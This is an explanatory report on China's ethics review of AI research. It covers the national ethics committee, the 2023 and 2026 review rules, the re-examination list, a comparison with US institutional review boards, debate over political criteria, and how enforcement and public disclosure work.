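# Assessments of China's Science and Technology Ethics Committee and its oversight of AI

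## What does China's AI ethics review require, and what part does the national committee play?

China requires universities, research institutes, hospitals and companies to submit some of their artificial intelligence (AI) work to ethics review. A committee reads the project plan, weighs the likely harm against the likely benefit, and approves the plan, sends it back or rejects it. The practice comes from medical research on human subjects. In 2022 the Chinese Communist Party and the government set out to extend it to every science, and in 2026 ten government departments and scientific bodies issued rules specifically for AI.

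The National Science and Technology Ethics Committee (the national committee) guides the ethics review system as a whole but does not review projects itself. The Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST) coordinates ethics supervision across all the sciences, and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) leads on AI. Other ministries and the provincial authorities supervise the organisations under them. Each organisation that does research sets up an in-house ethics committee to review its projects, or commissions an outside body, called a service centre, to review them.

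### The national committee

The Party's central commission on reform, which Xi Jinping heads, approved the plan for a national committee on 24 July 2019, according to China Daily's *国家科技伦理委员会(guójiā kējì lúnlǐ wěiyuánhuì)* (2019). Less than a year earlier, a Chinese scientist had caused an international outcry by claiming to have made the first genome-edited babies. The government released few details at the time about how the committee would work, according to a report on the Center for Genetics and Society's website.

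The committee's powers became clearer in March 2022, when the general offices of the Party and of the State Council, China's cabinet, issued a policy document on research ethics (the 2022 Opinions). The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, published an English translation, *Opinions on Strengthening the Governance of Science and Technology Ethics* (2025). The document directed the committee to guide and coordinate the building of the whole ethics governance system and to draw up the list of high-risk research. It also required ministries and provinces to report regularly to the committee and accept its supervision. MOST ran the committee's secretariat.

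A year later the Party reorganised the top of Chinese science policy. The plan, available in English as CSET's *Reform Plan for Party and State Institutions*, created a Central Science and Technology Commission to take the main decisions on science for the Party leadership, and made MOST responsible for running the Commission's executive body. It also put the national committee under the Commission, and so under the Party, as an "academic and professional expert committee". The committee was no longer a decision-making and coordinating body of the State Council, and it lost its formal authority to coordinate ministries. China Policy's *details of new central scitech commission revealed* (2023) interprets the change as a new, direct reporting line to the Commission.

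The national committee played different roles in two sets of ethics rules issued in 2023. In February the National Health Commission and three other bodies issued rules for biomedical research, which the national committee "deliberated and adopted", according to the notice at the head of the National Health Commission's *Measures for Ethical Review of Life Science and Medical Research* (2023). In September MOST and nine other bodies issued trial rules on ethics review for all the sciences (the 2023 Measures). The Central Science and Technology Commission approved these, according to the issuing notice, 科技部's *科技伦理审查办法（试行）* (2023) (科技部 is MOST's Chinese name). The national committee's only task in the 2023 Measures is to advise MOST, which "should listen to" its opinions on important matters of supervision, in the wording of CSET's *(Trial) Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Reviews*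 (2025).

The national committee also lost responsibility for the list of high-risk research. It was assigned to write the list in 2022, but the 2023 Measures made MOST responsible for publishing it, and the 2026 AI rules put MIIT and MOST jointly in charge of a separate list for AI. None of the 37 articles of the AI rules mentions the national committee, and it is not among the ten issuing bodies in GMT8 Press' *Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and nine other departments* (2026). MOST is still free to consult the committee, and its members may have influence in private, but the written rules no longer give it any decisions to make.

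What the committee does put its name to is guidance for particular fields. It works through subcommittees, and at least three of their guidelines bear on AI:

- Brain-computer interfaces, February 2024. These devices pass signals between a brain and a machine, often with a machine-learning model to decode them. The AI ethics subcommittee wrote the guidelines and MOST released them for researchers to consult, as it announced in 科技部's *《脑机接口研究伦理指引》和《人—非人动物嵌合体研究伦理指引》发布* (2024).
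- AI in medical imaging, August 2026. Here the medical ethics subcommittee was the author, not the AI one. Patients may withdraw permission to use their data at any time, and doctors keep the final decision on a diagnosis, according to Xinhua's *China issues ethical guidelines for AI medical imaging* (2026).
- Intelligent robots, 30 November 2026. The AI ethics subcommittee wrote these and MOST released them, as the Xinhua reporter 温 (2026), in *我国发布伦理指引规范智能机器人研发*, set out.

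Under the robot guidelines, a robot must be clearly marked as a robot, and people must be able to pause, adjust or stop it. Developers of robots for long-term companionship may not optimise for longer use or stronger emotional attachment. For robots that keep learning after release, developers must set the points at which a human has to confirm a decision. Despite this firm wording, MOST offers the guidelines to institutions and researchers for reference only, as *智能机器人研发迎伦理指引 确保人类拥有必要干预和最终控制能力* (谷, 2026) reported in the People's Daily. They are not directly binding, but an in-house committee can adopt them as a standard.

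A separate expert body on AI governance, not the national committee, issued the earlier and much broader Ethical Norms for New Generation AI in September 2021, according to MOST's announcement, *《新一代人工智能伦理规范》发布* (2021).

### The rules, from 2022 to 2026

The 2022 Opinions set out principles and made organisations responsible for the ethics of their own research. The 2023 Measures, in force since 1 December 2023, turned this into a procedure for everything from animal experiments to algorithms. In August 2025 MIIT and ten other bodies published a draft for AI alone, available in English as CSET's *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services* (2026). The final version (the 2026 AI Measures) is dated 20 March 2026 and took effect on issue, although MIIT announced it only on 3 April, according to Xinhua's *China issues guideline for AI ethics governance*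 (2026). It does not replace the 2023 Measures. In its explanation, *加强人工智能科技伦理治理 保障产业高质量发展* (2026), MIIT (工信部) treats the older rules as the common base and the new ones as an adaptation to AI, and the older rules apply to anything the new ones don't cover.

### One project through the review

As written, the 2026 AI Measures require ethics review for AI research and development that may raise ethical risks for human dignity, public order, life and health, the environment or sustainable development. For example, a private company that wants to develop software for driverless lorries in an open-pit mine needs a review because a lorry could kill someone. A project with no such risks doesn't need a review unless another law requires it.

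The final rules do not clearly require every company developing AI to have its own ethics committee. The relevant article refers back to the 2023 Measures, which impose that duty on organisations in AI, medicine and the life sciences whose research touches "sensitive" areas of ethics, but do not define "sensitive". Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* (2026), which contains a full unofficial translation, overstates the duty in its introduction, where it says that all universities, research institutions and companies engaged in AI development must set up a committee. The final text is still stricter than the August 2025 draft, which asked for committees only from organisations with "the necessary prerequisites".

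A company that has no committee, or whose committee cannot do the review, applies to a service centre. These centres are at an early stage. According to Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026), MIIT launched a pilot programme in May 2026 in the provinces that host national pilot zones for the AI industry, and its tasks included "exploring the building of" such centres.

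The leader of the lorry project then submits a project plan, an assessment of the ethical risks, and a signed promise to follow the rules on ethics and research integrity. The plan covers the project's aims, staff and funding, how the algorithms work, where the data come from, how the team will test the system, and who is likely to use the product. The risk assessment includes plans for monitoring and for emergencies. The 2025 draft would have required applicants to assess the risks of "intended use, misuse, and abuse", but the final text mentions only the expected application. Applicants therefore do not have to raise misuse themselves, though a committee may still ask about it.

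Under the 2023 Measures, a review committee needs at least seven members, some of them from other organisations. At least five members must attend a full review, with the chair or a deputy presiding. Those present must include people from the backgrounds the rules prescribe, including AI technology, its applications, ethics and law. Outside specialists may advise but not vote. A decision needs the support of two-thirds of the members present, which means four at a meeting of five.

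The members concentrate on six criteria:

- Human well-being: whether the project has scientific and social value, and whether its benefits justify its risks.
- Fairness and justice: whether the choice of training data and the design of the system are reasonable, and whether the developers guard against bias, discrimination and "algorithmic exploitation", a term Geopolitechs connects with the treatment of ride-hailing and food-delivery workers.
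- Controllability and trustworthiness: whether the system copes with open environments, extreme situations and interference, whether users can steer it and step in, and whether there are plans for monitoring and for emergencies.
- Transparency and explainability: whether the developers reasonably disclose the system's purpose, logic and potential risks, and use effective technical means to make it easier to explain.
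- Accountability and traceability: whether logs record enough about data, algorithms and models at each stage to trace a fault, and whether the staff have the right qualifications.
- Privacy protection: whether the handling of data keeps private information safe.

The 2025 draft had five criteria, and privacy was not a separate one. The third criterion would presumably take up most of the meeting on the mining lorries, with questions such as what the software does in heavy dust or how fast an operator can take over. No criterion has a pass mark, so two competent committees could read the same plan and disagree about whether a system is controllable enough, and both decisions would be consistent with the rules.

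The committee has 30 calendar days from accepting an application to decide, and may extend the time for complicated cases. It can approve the project, refuse it, or reach a third decision, which the Geopolitechs translation renders as "approval after modification". The Chinese original, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology's *人工智能科技伦理审查与服务办法（试行）* (2026), has 修改后再审, which means "revise and review again". A revised plan therefore has to go back to the committee and may still fail. An applicant who objects has three working days to appeal to the body that made the decision. If that body finds the grounds sufficient, it decides again within seven working days.

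After approving a project, the committee checks on it, generally at least every 12 months, and can suspend or stop the work. The project leader must report any change in the risks.

Two committee members can review a project without a full meeting if its risks are no greater than those of daily life, if the team is making a small change to an approved plan that does not worsen the balance of risk and benefit, or if the review is a follow-up check on a project that has not changed much. The case goes to a full meeting if either member has doubts, the two disagree, or the result is negative. An emergency procedure covers events such as public health crises, and the committee should generally finish these reviews within 72 hours.

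### Expert re-examination

The lorry project has a further stage to pass, since it belongs to a kind of work that the authorities consider too risky to leave to in-house review. MIIT and MOST keep a list of such work, the re-examination list, and may change it as needed. It has three entries:

1. systems that merge human and machine and strongly affect people's behaviour, psychology and emotions, or life and health;
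2. algorithms, applications and systems that can mobilise public opinion or guide social consciousness;
3. highly autonomous systems for automated decisions in settings with risks to safety or personal health.

The 2023 Measures listed seven categories for all the sciences, including work such as altering the genes of human embryos and putting human stem cells into animal embryos. The AI list repeats the last three almost word for word. The new rules added no category for AI capabilities developed between 2023 and 2026.

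Once the in-house committee or service centre has given its preliminary approval, the company applies to its provincial authority for re-examination. A large enterprise under the central government would apply to the responsible ministry instead. The authority assembles a panel of at least five people, drawn from specialists in the field and experts in subjects such as ethics and law. Nobody may re-examine a project that their own committee has reviewed. The panel checks whether the first committee's opinion complied with the rules and assessed the risks adequately and reasonably. It must also take account of "the actual situation of China's S&T development", which leaves room for industrial as well as ethical considerations. Two-thirds of the whole panel must support its verdict, and the authority should reply within 30 days. If both stages run on schedule, our mining company waits about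 two months.

The in-house committee then makes the final decision based on the panel's opinion. The authority may also hand the re-examination to a service centre, but not one that originally reviewed the project. The 2025 draft lacked this safeguard. Some AI products can skip the re-examination because they already go through another registration or approval scheme that covers ethics.

For a project on the list, follow-up reviews generally come at least every six months, and a major change in the risks requires a new review and re-examination. The organisation must also enter the project in MOST's national register and report on it every year. Follow-up reviews can use the lighter two-member route if the project has not changed much, since nothing in the articles excludes listed projects from it.

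### Who assesses the system

Most outside assessments of Chinese ethics review come from people who have read the rules, often in translation, and few come from anyone who has watched a committee at work. CSET supplies many of the English translations, and its notes include some assessment. Its translator points out, for instance, that the 2022 document was drafted as "Guiding Opinions" but issued as "Opinions", a less authoritative type of document. In May 2026 CSET wrote that it was translating the final AI Measures. It is unclear whether that translation has been published, so English readers may still depend on unofficial ones, with errors like the one over "revise and review again".

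DigiChina, a project at Stanford University, translates and comments on Chinese technology policy. It has covered related rules, such as those on generative AI services, but it is unclear whether it has assessed ethics review. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank in Washington, studies how China makes its AI regulations. Concordia AI, an independent organisation in Beijing, follows Chinese work on AI safety and benefits from being close to the people who do it.

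Chinese scholars tend to write for institutions that have to apply the rules. *《科技伦理审查办法(试行)》的解读与实施思考* (周, 孙 and 周, 2024), an article in a medical ethics journal, identifies the list of high-risk work and expert re-examination as the main innovations of the 2023 Measures. This article, too, is a reading of the text. Commentary in the state press is more positive. *Guideline Released for Trustworthy AI* (Yao, 2026) quotes Wei Yiming, whom it introduces as an expert in industry and information technology, calling the 2026 AI Measures an "important extension, refinement and improvement" of the existing system.

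Some of these commentators are judging their own colleagues' work. Gong Ke, who praised the robot guidelines in an interview with 刘 (2026), in *释放机器人创新潜能 守住人类安全底线*, sits on the AI ethics subcommittee that wrote them. Wang Guoyu, who explained the medical imaging guidelines to 刘 (2026), in *从原则倡导到精细指导，AI医学影像伦理治理迈出关键一步*, sits on the medical subcommittee. Their remarks are good evidence of what the drafters intended, but not of how well the system works. Both said that review committees need to get better at handling risks that change during a project, but neither criticized the system more directly.

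## How does the review differ from a Western research ethics board, and are its criteria political?

The closest American counterpart to a Chinese in-house ethics committee is the institutional review board (IRB), which reviews research on human subjects. Britain and many other countries have similar bodies under other names. IRBs follow a federal regulation called the Common Rule. Its text, which the US health department (HHS) published as *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018), has much in common with China's 2023 Measures. Under both, outside specialists may advise a committee but not vote, projects that carry no more risk than daily life can go through a lighter procedure, and only a full committee meeting can reject a project.

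The two systems differ more in their reach and in who may look at a project again:

| | US Common Rule | China's 2023 Measures and 2026 AI Measures |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers review | Research on living people, their identifiable private information or their biological samples, if a federal department conducts, supports or regulates it | Research on people or their data, work with laboratory animals, and any other research or development that may raise ethical risks, for example to health or public order |
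| Smallest committee | Five members, including a scientist, a non-scientist and someone from outside the institution | Seven members, including specialists in the field, in ethics and in law, people of different genders, and people from other organisations |
| Votes for approval | A majority of those present | Two-thirds of those present |
| What the committee weighs | Risks to the subjects against benefits to them and the importance of the knowledge | Risks of the project against its benefits, including its value to society |
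| Who can look again | Officials of the institution, who may block an approved project but not revive a rejected one | For projects on the re-examination list, a panel that a ministry or province organises |

The Chinese rules require more expertise. An IRB needs no ethicist, and it needs no lawyer if some members know the relevant law. However, it cannot hold a full meeting without a member whose main concerns lie outside science, while the Chinese rules reserve no seat for a layperson. The Chinese rules also require a larger majority for approval. The smallest possible IRB can approve a study with two votes at a meeting of three, while the smallest Chinese meeting needs four votes out of five.

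China adds a stage in which a government-organised panel judges the first committee's work on a particular project. In the United States, the institution itself handles most further review of an approved project, although federal departments also evaluate the proposals they fund. Neither country's further review helps a researcher whose project the committee has refused. An IRB must give its reasons and let the researcher respond, while a Chinese applicant can appeal only to the committee that refused the project.

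### AI research without human subjects

For AI, the most important difference is what triggers a review. The Common Rule defines a human subject as a living person with whom researchers interact or whose identifiable private information they obtain or use. A team that trains a model on public web pages may therefore have no human subjects. Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021) reported in *ESR* that IRBs such as Stanford University's review studies of human behaviour but not studies of algorithms, so most AI research falls outside their remit. The company developing driverless mining lorries, which needs two rounds of review in China, would normally need no IRB review if it used its own money and ran no experiments on people.

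Even when a project has human subjects, the American board's review is still narrower. Suppose a university team wants to test how well a chatbot can change the political opinions of 200 volunteers. An IRB would ask whether the volunteers had given informed consent, whether the experiment might distress them and who could see their answers. It would not ask what a political party or a government might later do with the chatbot. Under the regulation, IRBs "should not consider possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained" as research risks, and the regulation gives effects on public policy as an example. The exclusion is one-sided, because the board may count the importance of the knowledge as a benefit.

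A Chinese committee would have to consider much the same points about the volunteers, since the 2023 Measures also cover consent, recruitment, compensation and vulnerable groups. It would also ask whether the chatbot had social value, and the team would have to name the fields in which it expected people to use the chatbot. But the team would not have to raise possible misuse.

American practice is a little broader than the wording of the Common Rule. SACHRP, a federal advisory committee, recommended in *The Protection of Non-Subjects from Research Harm* that IRBs also try to reduce risks to people who are not subjects but whom the research may harm, and noted that many boards already do so. That would cover a bystander at a road test of a driverless car, but not people whose jobs or opinions the finished technology might affect years later.

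Several Western organisations have tried to fill this gap outside the IRB system. Microsoft Research set up an ethics review programme in 2013 and Google DeepMind set up a review committee in 2019, according to *Human participants in AI research* (2023). NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, began to ask researchers about the broader impacts of their work, though only after they had finished it. IRBs are less concerned with these impacts, according to *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021).

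Stanford's Ethics and Society Review, which Bernstein and colleagues designed, comes closer to the Chinese system because it acts before a project starts. Researchers applying to a large AI funding programme at the university attach a short statement of the risks their project poses to society and how they will reduce them. A team building an AI system to keep students from dropping out might note that the system could learn to concentrate on the students who are easiest to keep, and might bring in a specialist on inclusive education. The programme first selects proposals on their merits. A panel from fields including anthropology, computer science and medicine then discusses the risks with the researchers, and the programme releases the money only after this discussion is finished.

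In its first year the panel handled 41 proposals. It went back to the researchers at least once on all the large projects and on 29% of the small ones. Its most frequent concerns included harm to minority groups and dual use, meaning that the same research could be used for harm. Of the researchers who responded to a survey, 58% felt that the process had influenced the design of their project, and all were willing to go through it again. The respondents depended on the programme for money, and the survey covered only one year at one university. Still, their answers are some evidence of how a review works in practice, which a comparison of written rules cannot provide.

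The Stanford scheme applies only within one funding programme, which keeps the final decision, whereas China's rules apply to companies and universities regardless of who pays. But Bernstein and colleagues saw an advantage in working without a regulation, because they could change the process as they learned. They warned that a board with a complicated rulebook may end up producing "ethical window dressing". Their concern was IRBs, but a Chinese company committee filling in forms for its ministry could have the same problem.

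### What China borrowed from medicine

In *The History and Functions of Science and Technology Ethics Committees* (Huang 2024), Huang Peng, a philosopher at Fudan University in Shanghai, traces the medical origins of China's ethics review system. After the Second World War, the judges who tried Nazi doctors for experiments on prisoners set out the Nuremberg Code, whose principles include informed consent. The World Medical Association built on the code in its 1964 Declaration of Helsinki, and in 1975 it added that an independent committee should examine the plan for each experiment on people. China's medical profession proposed hospital ethics committees in 1994, and in 2021 official policy brought medicine, the life sciences and AI under one concept of ethics review.

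The American hospital committees that Huang describes, some of which decided in the 1970s which patients would get scarce dialysis machines, dealt with treatment rather than research. But his reason for extending committees to AI does not depend on them. He argues that lawmakers who regulate a new technology early may stifle it because they understand too little about it, while those who wait until they understand it may no longer be able to control it. A committee can review each project in advance without waiting for a law. Huang notes that the European Union and UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, have also recommended ethics committees for AI.

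Huang thinks someone should screen out illegal projects before they reach the committee, leaving it with the hard cases that the law doesn't settle. He expects its members to look for a judgement they can all accept, which seldom requires winning an argument about ethical theory. In practice, he thinks a fair and open procedure matters more than the depth of the debate.

Other Chinese specialists doubted early on that the medical model would fit AI. *Research ethics* (Jia, 2020) records a discussion among scientists and ethicists that the journal National Science Review held while the government was still setting up the national committee. Zeng Yi, an AI scientist at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, said that ethics in the life sciences is largely about how researchers conduct experiments, while in AI it extends from research to the product in use. Regulators would have to deal with the products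 as well as the researchers. Duan Weiwen, a philosopher at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, wanted concrete checks before AI was widely used, such as whether anyone could interpret the algorithm. The 2026 AI Measures partly address both points through a criterion on explainability and follow-up reviews after approval, though a committee still starts from a project plan, much as it would for a drug trial.

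Duan also thought that local hospital boards lacked the knowledge to judge cutting-edge research and that the national committee should do it, but this did not happen. In the same discussion, the bioethicist Zhai Xiaomei predicted that riskier projects would go up to a provincial or ministerial body, which was closer to the eventual design. Her colleague Qiu Renzong rejected the idea that China needed an ethics of its own. In the conversation that Jia published, he said it would be "ridiculous" to invoke Chinese culture against the international consensus on protecting research subjects.

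### Is "public order" a political test?

In the introductory summary to its translation of the August 2025 draft, CSET interpreted the AI rules politically, writing that ethics committees have to confirm that a technology does not endanger human lives "or undermine the Communist Party-led social order". The quoted phrase is CSET's own, and neither the draft's five criteria nor the final version's six mention the Party. CSET doesn't cite an article for its interpretation, but the rules contain four possible grounds for it.

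The criterion most likely to be political is "public order". The article on scope requires a review of projects that may put health, human dignity, the environment or public order at risk. Public order is not among the criteria for the review itself, so a committee could consider it only when judging whether a project's risks are in reasonable proportion to its benefits. The AI Measures do not define the term, which could cover disruption caused by a failure of traffic-control software or by a street protest. Chinese criminal law includes among its public-order offences "picking quarrels and provoking trouble", a charge that the police have often used against critics of the government, so CSET's interpretation is plausible.

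The rules also require everyone who works on AI to comply with the Constitution. Article 1 forbids anyone to damage the socialist system and, since 2018, has called the Party's leadership the defining feature of Chinese socialism. A committee could refuse a project on that basis. But complying with the Constitution is a general duty that research organisations would have anyway, and it is not one of the review criteria. On Huang's model, compliance would come up in the legal screening, before the ethical discussion started.

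The 2022 Opinions contain the most explicit Party language. They take Xi Jinping Thought as their guide and call for strengthening "the Party's centralized and unified leadership" of science and technology, in CSET's translation. Both later sets of rules cite the Opinions as a basis. This language establishes who leads the system but gives a committee no criteria for assessing a particular AI system. Oddly, CSET's summary of the Opinions leaves out the political language and describes only which institutions are responsible and which fields need the most scrutiny.

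The best textual support for CSET's view is the re-examination list's entry on systems that can mobilise public opinion or guide social consciousness. The experiment with the persuasive chatbot might well fall under it. Such systems also cause concern outside China, and the EU's AI Act treats those meant to influence elections or voting as high-risk. But the Chinese entry does not say whom it is meant to protect. The panel could object to the chatbot because it manipulates people, or because it might persuade them of something the Party dislikes, and would not have to justify either objection by reference to the list. The panel would also measure the first committee's opinion against "relevant national provisions", a very open-ended phrase.

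The 2023 rules on generative AI services, enforced by China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), explicitly require providers to uphold "core socialist values" and prohibit content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system. The ethics rules have no such passage. This is evidence against CSET's summary of the ethics criteria, but it doesn't show that Chinese AI escapes political control. If a product skips expert re-examination because it registers with the CAC, the CAC would carry out the political checks without the ethics panel.

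Another political consideration, unrelated to dissent, is easier to find in the text. The panel must consider the state of China's technological development. Qiu recalled in the 2020 discussion that some policymakers had seen strict oversight abroad as an opportunity for China to move faster with looser rules. Some of them may well read the clause on technological development as a reason to be lenient with an important industry.

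### Familiar words, disputed meanings

Geopolitechs found the six criteria broadly in line with the principles of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, and with the EU's AI Act. This is a fair reading of the criteria's headings. Geopolitechs also saw a stronger emphasis on controllability and risk prevention in how China implements the criteria, which it called a more engineering-oriented approach. That remark was premature in April 2026, a month before MIIT launched its pilot programme for AI ethics review. When the pilot began, Xinhua gave algorithmic discrimination and emotional dependence on AI as examples of the risks that prompted it, both of which would also fit in a European policy paper.

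SESEC, a European office that follows technical standards in China, was more cautious about the similarity. In *China Issues New Regulations on AI Ethics Review for Responsible Development*, it wrote that the Chinese list of high-risk work resembles the EU's approach in concept, but only triggers another review and does not formally classify AI systems. The Chinese definitions are also broader, which bears on whether the criteria are political because it leaves more to the people applying them.

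Chinese and Western texts on AI ethics may use the same words to mean different things, as MERICS, a research institute in Berlin that studies China, argued in *Lofty principles, conflicting incentives* (2021). In its view, when China's 2019 AI principles mention human rights, they do not endorse liberal democratic values, and "societal security" means stability and collective well-being as the Party defines them. MERICS took the concern for ethics to be real. It described Chinese academics, companies and citizens pressing for limits on AI, and a successful lawsuit against a wildlife park that had introduced facial recognition at its gates. But the same government used AI for mass surveillance and ethnic profiling, and its data protection rules restrained companies far more than the police. MERICS argued that the leadership saw no contradiction in this, because it ranks security and stability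 above individual rights.

Angshuman Kaushik (2021), in *AI Ethics*, drew a similar contrast more bluntly. He found it mystifying that a country known for using facial recognition to track Uighurs, a mostly Muslim minority, should publish a code of AI ethics. He made a separate complaint that the code was loosely drafted, though some of the problem was probably the translation. One phrase he found hard to follow said managers should "rush for quick success", while the Chinese original warns them not to.

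Both assessments were written before the review system existed, and Kaushik was writing about the 2021 Ethical Norms, which a different body issued. The assessments are good reasons not to take words like "fairness" at face value, but they aren't evidence of how a committee applies the fairness criterion, because no committee had yet had to apply it.

Zeng Yi, who had doubted the medical analogy in 2020, welcomed the new system two years later. In *Deep Coordination among Development, Ethics, and Governance of Science and Technology* (2022), he presented the 2022 Opinions as a Chinese contribution to the well-being of humanity, and stressed respect for life and the public's right to know about a technology and choose whether to use it. He also questioned whether low-risk AI work needed a full review and suggested that developers might simply register it. Zeng sat on an official committee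 on AI governance at the time, so his account is good evidence of the ideals behind the policy but weaker evidence of how officials would apply it.

The government presents its AI ethics abroad in similar terms. An international action plan on AI ethics, prepared under MIIT's guidance, was released on 17 July 2026 at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. It refers to the global public good and is presented as falling within the UN's Pact for the Future, according to Xinhua's *China releases action plan on international AI ethics governance* (2026). MIIT promised to protect the interests of women, children, older people and people with disabilities, and to encourage the sharing of technology for explaining AI systems and reducing bias. Xinhua's report mentions neither the Party nor socialist values. It does say that countries should act "in light of their national conditions", which would allow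 China and a European democracy to sign up to the same principle and apply it quite differently.

A few published decisions would do more to show whether the criteria are political than another reading of the articles. If a panel rejected the chatbot experiment, its reasons would show whether it objected to manipulation or to the opinions themselves, and its decision on a system that steers people towards the Party's views would be a useful comparison. A company that sells the police software for recognising people's ethnicity would be a harder test. The fairness criterion covers discrimination and makes no exception for government customers, so an in-house committee that applied it literally would have to challenge its own company over a product. Neither CSET nor those who see the criteria as conventional cite a decision of either kind.

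## Is the review enforced, and can outsiders check it?

Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment compared three approaches to AI governance inside the Chinese bureaucracy in *China's New AI Governance Initiatives Shouldn't Be Ignored* (2022), published two months before the 2022 Opinions. The CAC was writing binding rules for online algorithms. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under MIIT, was developing ways to test and certify AI systems. MOST took the lightest approach, publishing ethical principles and relying on companies and researchers to supervise themselves. Sheehan thought this did not fit a government that was becoming more hands-on with technology, and that the mismatch could weaken MOST's efforts.

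Part of that judgement is now out of date, because the 2023 Measures required some organisations to have ethics committees and gave government-organised panels a role in reviewing the riskiest projects. Sheehan had also suggested that rules for driverless vehicles or medical AI might give MIIT a chance to take the lead from the CAC. MIIT did take the lead on AI ethics review in 2026, though more from MOST than from the CAC.

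*China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (Concordia AI, 2026) points out that the final AI Measures also dropped the words "where conditions permit" from the duty to have a committee. The duty still depends on the undefined word "sensitive". Another edit may have loosened the rules. In the English translations, provinces and ministries "shall" write their own detailed rules in the August 2025 draft, but "may" do so in the final text.

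Sheehan's contrast with the CAC still holds. A week after MIIT announced the AI Measures, the CAC and four other agencies issued a regulation on AI companions that bans virtual partners and family members for minors, according to Concordia AI. A company cannot avoid that ban by arguing that the benefits outweigh the risks, which is the kind of argument an ethics committee is meant to consider.

### The developer decides first

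Organisations supervise themselves even before their ethics committees meet. Under the 2023 Measures, an organisation's own committee writes the method for assessing ethical risks, and the project leader applies for a review if the assessment shows that the project needs one. The committee then decides whether the project is on the list for re-examination by government-appointed experts, so the company with the driverless mining lorries decides for itself whether those experts see its software.

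An honest committee would have little doubt about lorries, but a company with a popular chatbot could sincerely argue that its product doesn't "mobilise public opinion", because nobody has defined the phrase. The China Center for Information Industry Development (CCID), a research institute linked to MIIT, consulted more than ten leading AI companies, including Huawei and Tencent, for its slides *人工智能伦理风险与治理研究* (CCID, 2025). The companies wanted a clearer definition of "public opinion properties and social mobilisation capability", the wording that determines which recommendation algorithms have to be registered. The re-examination list published a year later uses similar wording and still doesn't define it.

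The rules offer some protection against a committee that does what its employer wants. The organisation must give the committee staff, money and office space, and take "effective measures" to keep it independent. Members with a conflict of interest must withdraw. But the rules don't specify how many members must be outsiders, and they don't protect an employee who votes against the company's project.

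Organisations are also the first to investigate their own breaches. If the organisation itself or its leaders are under suspicion, the case goes to the government department above it or, if there is none, to the provincial science department. Anyone may complain to the organisation or the authorities. This is the only way an outsider can start the enforcement process, but the outsider would first have to know about the project.

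### What a breach can cost

The 2023 Measures list the main breaches, such as starting a project without approval, going beyond what the committee approved, or obtaining approval by fraud. Committee members can also face punishment for neglecting their duties. Neither those Measures nor the 2026 AI Measures set penalties of their own. Article 32 of the AI Measures instead refers to the laws on scientific progress, cybersecurity, data security and personal information.

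The draft named only the science law. The final version also names the cybersecurity law, possibly because an amendment to that law in October 2025, between the two versions, added provisions on AI and its ethical use, according to SESEC.

The science law matters most here, because it directly prohibits research and development that violates ethics. In CSET's translation, the consequences depend on the money involved and on how serious the breach is:

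- In any case, the offender must put the matter right. The order can come from a government department or from the researchers' own employer.
- If the project received public money or produced illegal income, the department must also end the project, recover the public money and confiscate the income.
- In serious cases, the department must announce the breach publicly, impose administrative penalties, and bar the offender for a time from publicly funded research and from applying for licences for related work.

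If the mining company skipped its review but had paid for everything itself and sold nothing yet, the only certain consequence would be an order to put things right. The article does not define "serious" or specify the amount of a fine. For a developer of medical devices or driverless cars, though, losing the right to apply for licences could be worse than a fine.

A serious breach of the personal information law can cost a company up to 50 million yuan or 5% of its annual turnover. That penalty looks more threatening than the science law's, but it is for mishandling personal data and applies whether or not the company held an ethics review. The science law is the more relevant threat to a company that handled its data properly but never asked its committee about the risks of its product.

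Punishment is still possible under other laws. In 2019, a court sent the scientist who made the genome-edited babies to prison for practising medicine illegally. But that case involved an international scandal and an existing criminal offence, and an AI company's failure to hold a meeting would not, on its own, involve either.

### Why the second look may pass to the CAC

Article 26 of the AI Measures lets some listed projects skip the expert panel. It names three areas where another scheme may already cover ethics: recommendation algorithms, "deep synthesis" (AI-generated or altered media) and generative AI services. The CAC runs the registration schemes in all three.

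The 2023 Measures had a similar exemption, but their only example of a qualifying scheme was official approval. The 2026 version adds registration and filing. It is unclear how thoroughly a qualifying scheme has to check ethics. In Geopolitechs's translation of the final text, ethical compliance must be a condition of approval "or" part of the regulation, while CSET's translation of the same passage in the draft has "and". If "or" is correct, a registration scheme that includes some supervision of ethics would be enough.

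The CAC's schemes probably meet at least the looser test. The rules on recommendation algorithms and on deep synthesis both require providers to have a system for ethics review, according to the law firm Zhong Lun's *Redefining Ethical Boundaries for AI-powered Research?* (2023). The firm added that an "active and functional" ethics committee had become a vital criterion for registering algorithms. It cited no cases and has an interest in making compliance sound urgent, but its clients do go through registration.

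The exemption could cover most of the public products in one of the list's three categories. Recommendation services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people already have to register, and the list uses almost the same description for systems that need panel review. A public chatbot or video app might therefore never go before a panel. The panels would then review only systems like the mining lorries, devices that merge human and machine, and persuasive systems that a laboratory builds but doesn't offer to the public.

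A company would still need its own committee's approval, and might take the CAC more seriously than a panel. Sheehan considered the CAC the most powerful of the three bodies he compared. But he also found it the most concerned with how AI spreads information, so it may pay less attention to other issues, such as whether users become emotionally dependent on a product. A panel reviews a plan before the work goes ahead, while registration applies to a service that is ready for the public or already in use. And if the CAC mainly checks that a committee exists, as Zhong Lun's account suggests, the committee's decisions may not be reviewed by anyone outside the company.

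The Geopolitechs introduction goes further, saying that the new system requires companies to submit proof of ethics review when they register algorithms. Its own translation of the AI Measures contains no such requirement. The claim may reflect what the CAC asks for in practice, which would fit with Zhong Lun's account, but having a working committee doesn't prove that it reviewed a particular algorithm. The introduction also describes compulsory algorithm audits for ride-hailing and food-delivery platforms, which are not in the articles of the Measures either.

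### What the public can see

Organisations must enter a new committee's members, charter and working rules in MOST's national register within 30 days. Within 30 days of the approval of a project on the re-examination list, they must also enter the project plan and the results of both reviews. By 31 March each year, they must report to the government on the committee's work and the progress of listed projects in the previous year. The first annual reports to cover the AI Measures are therefore due in March 2027.

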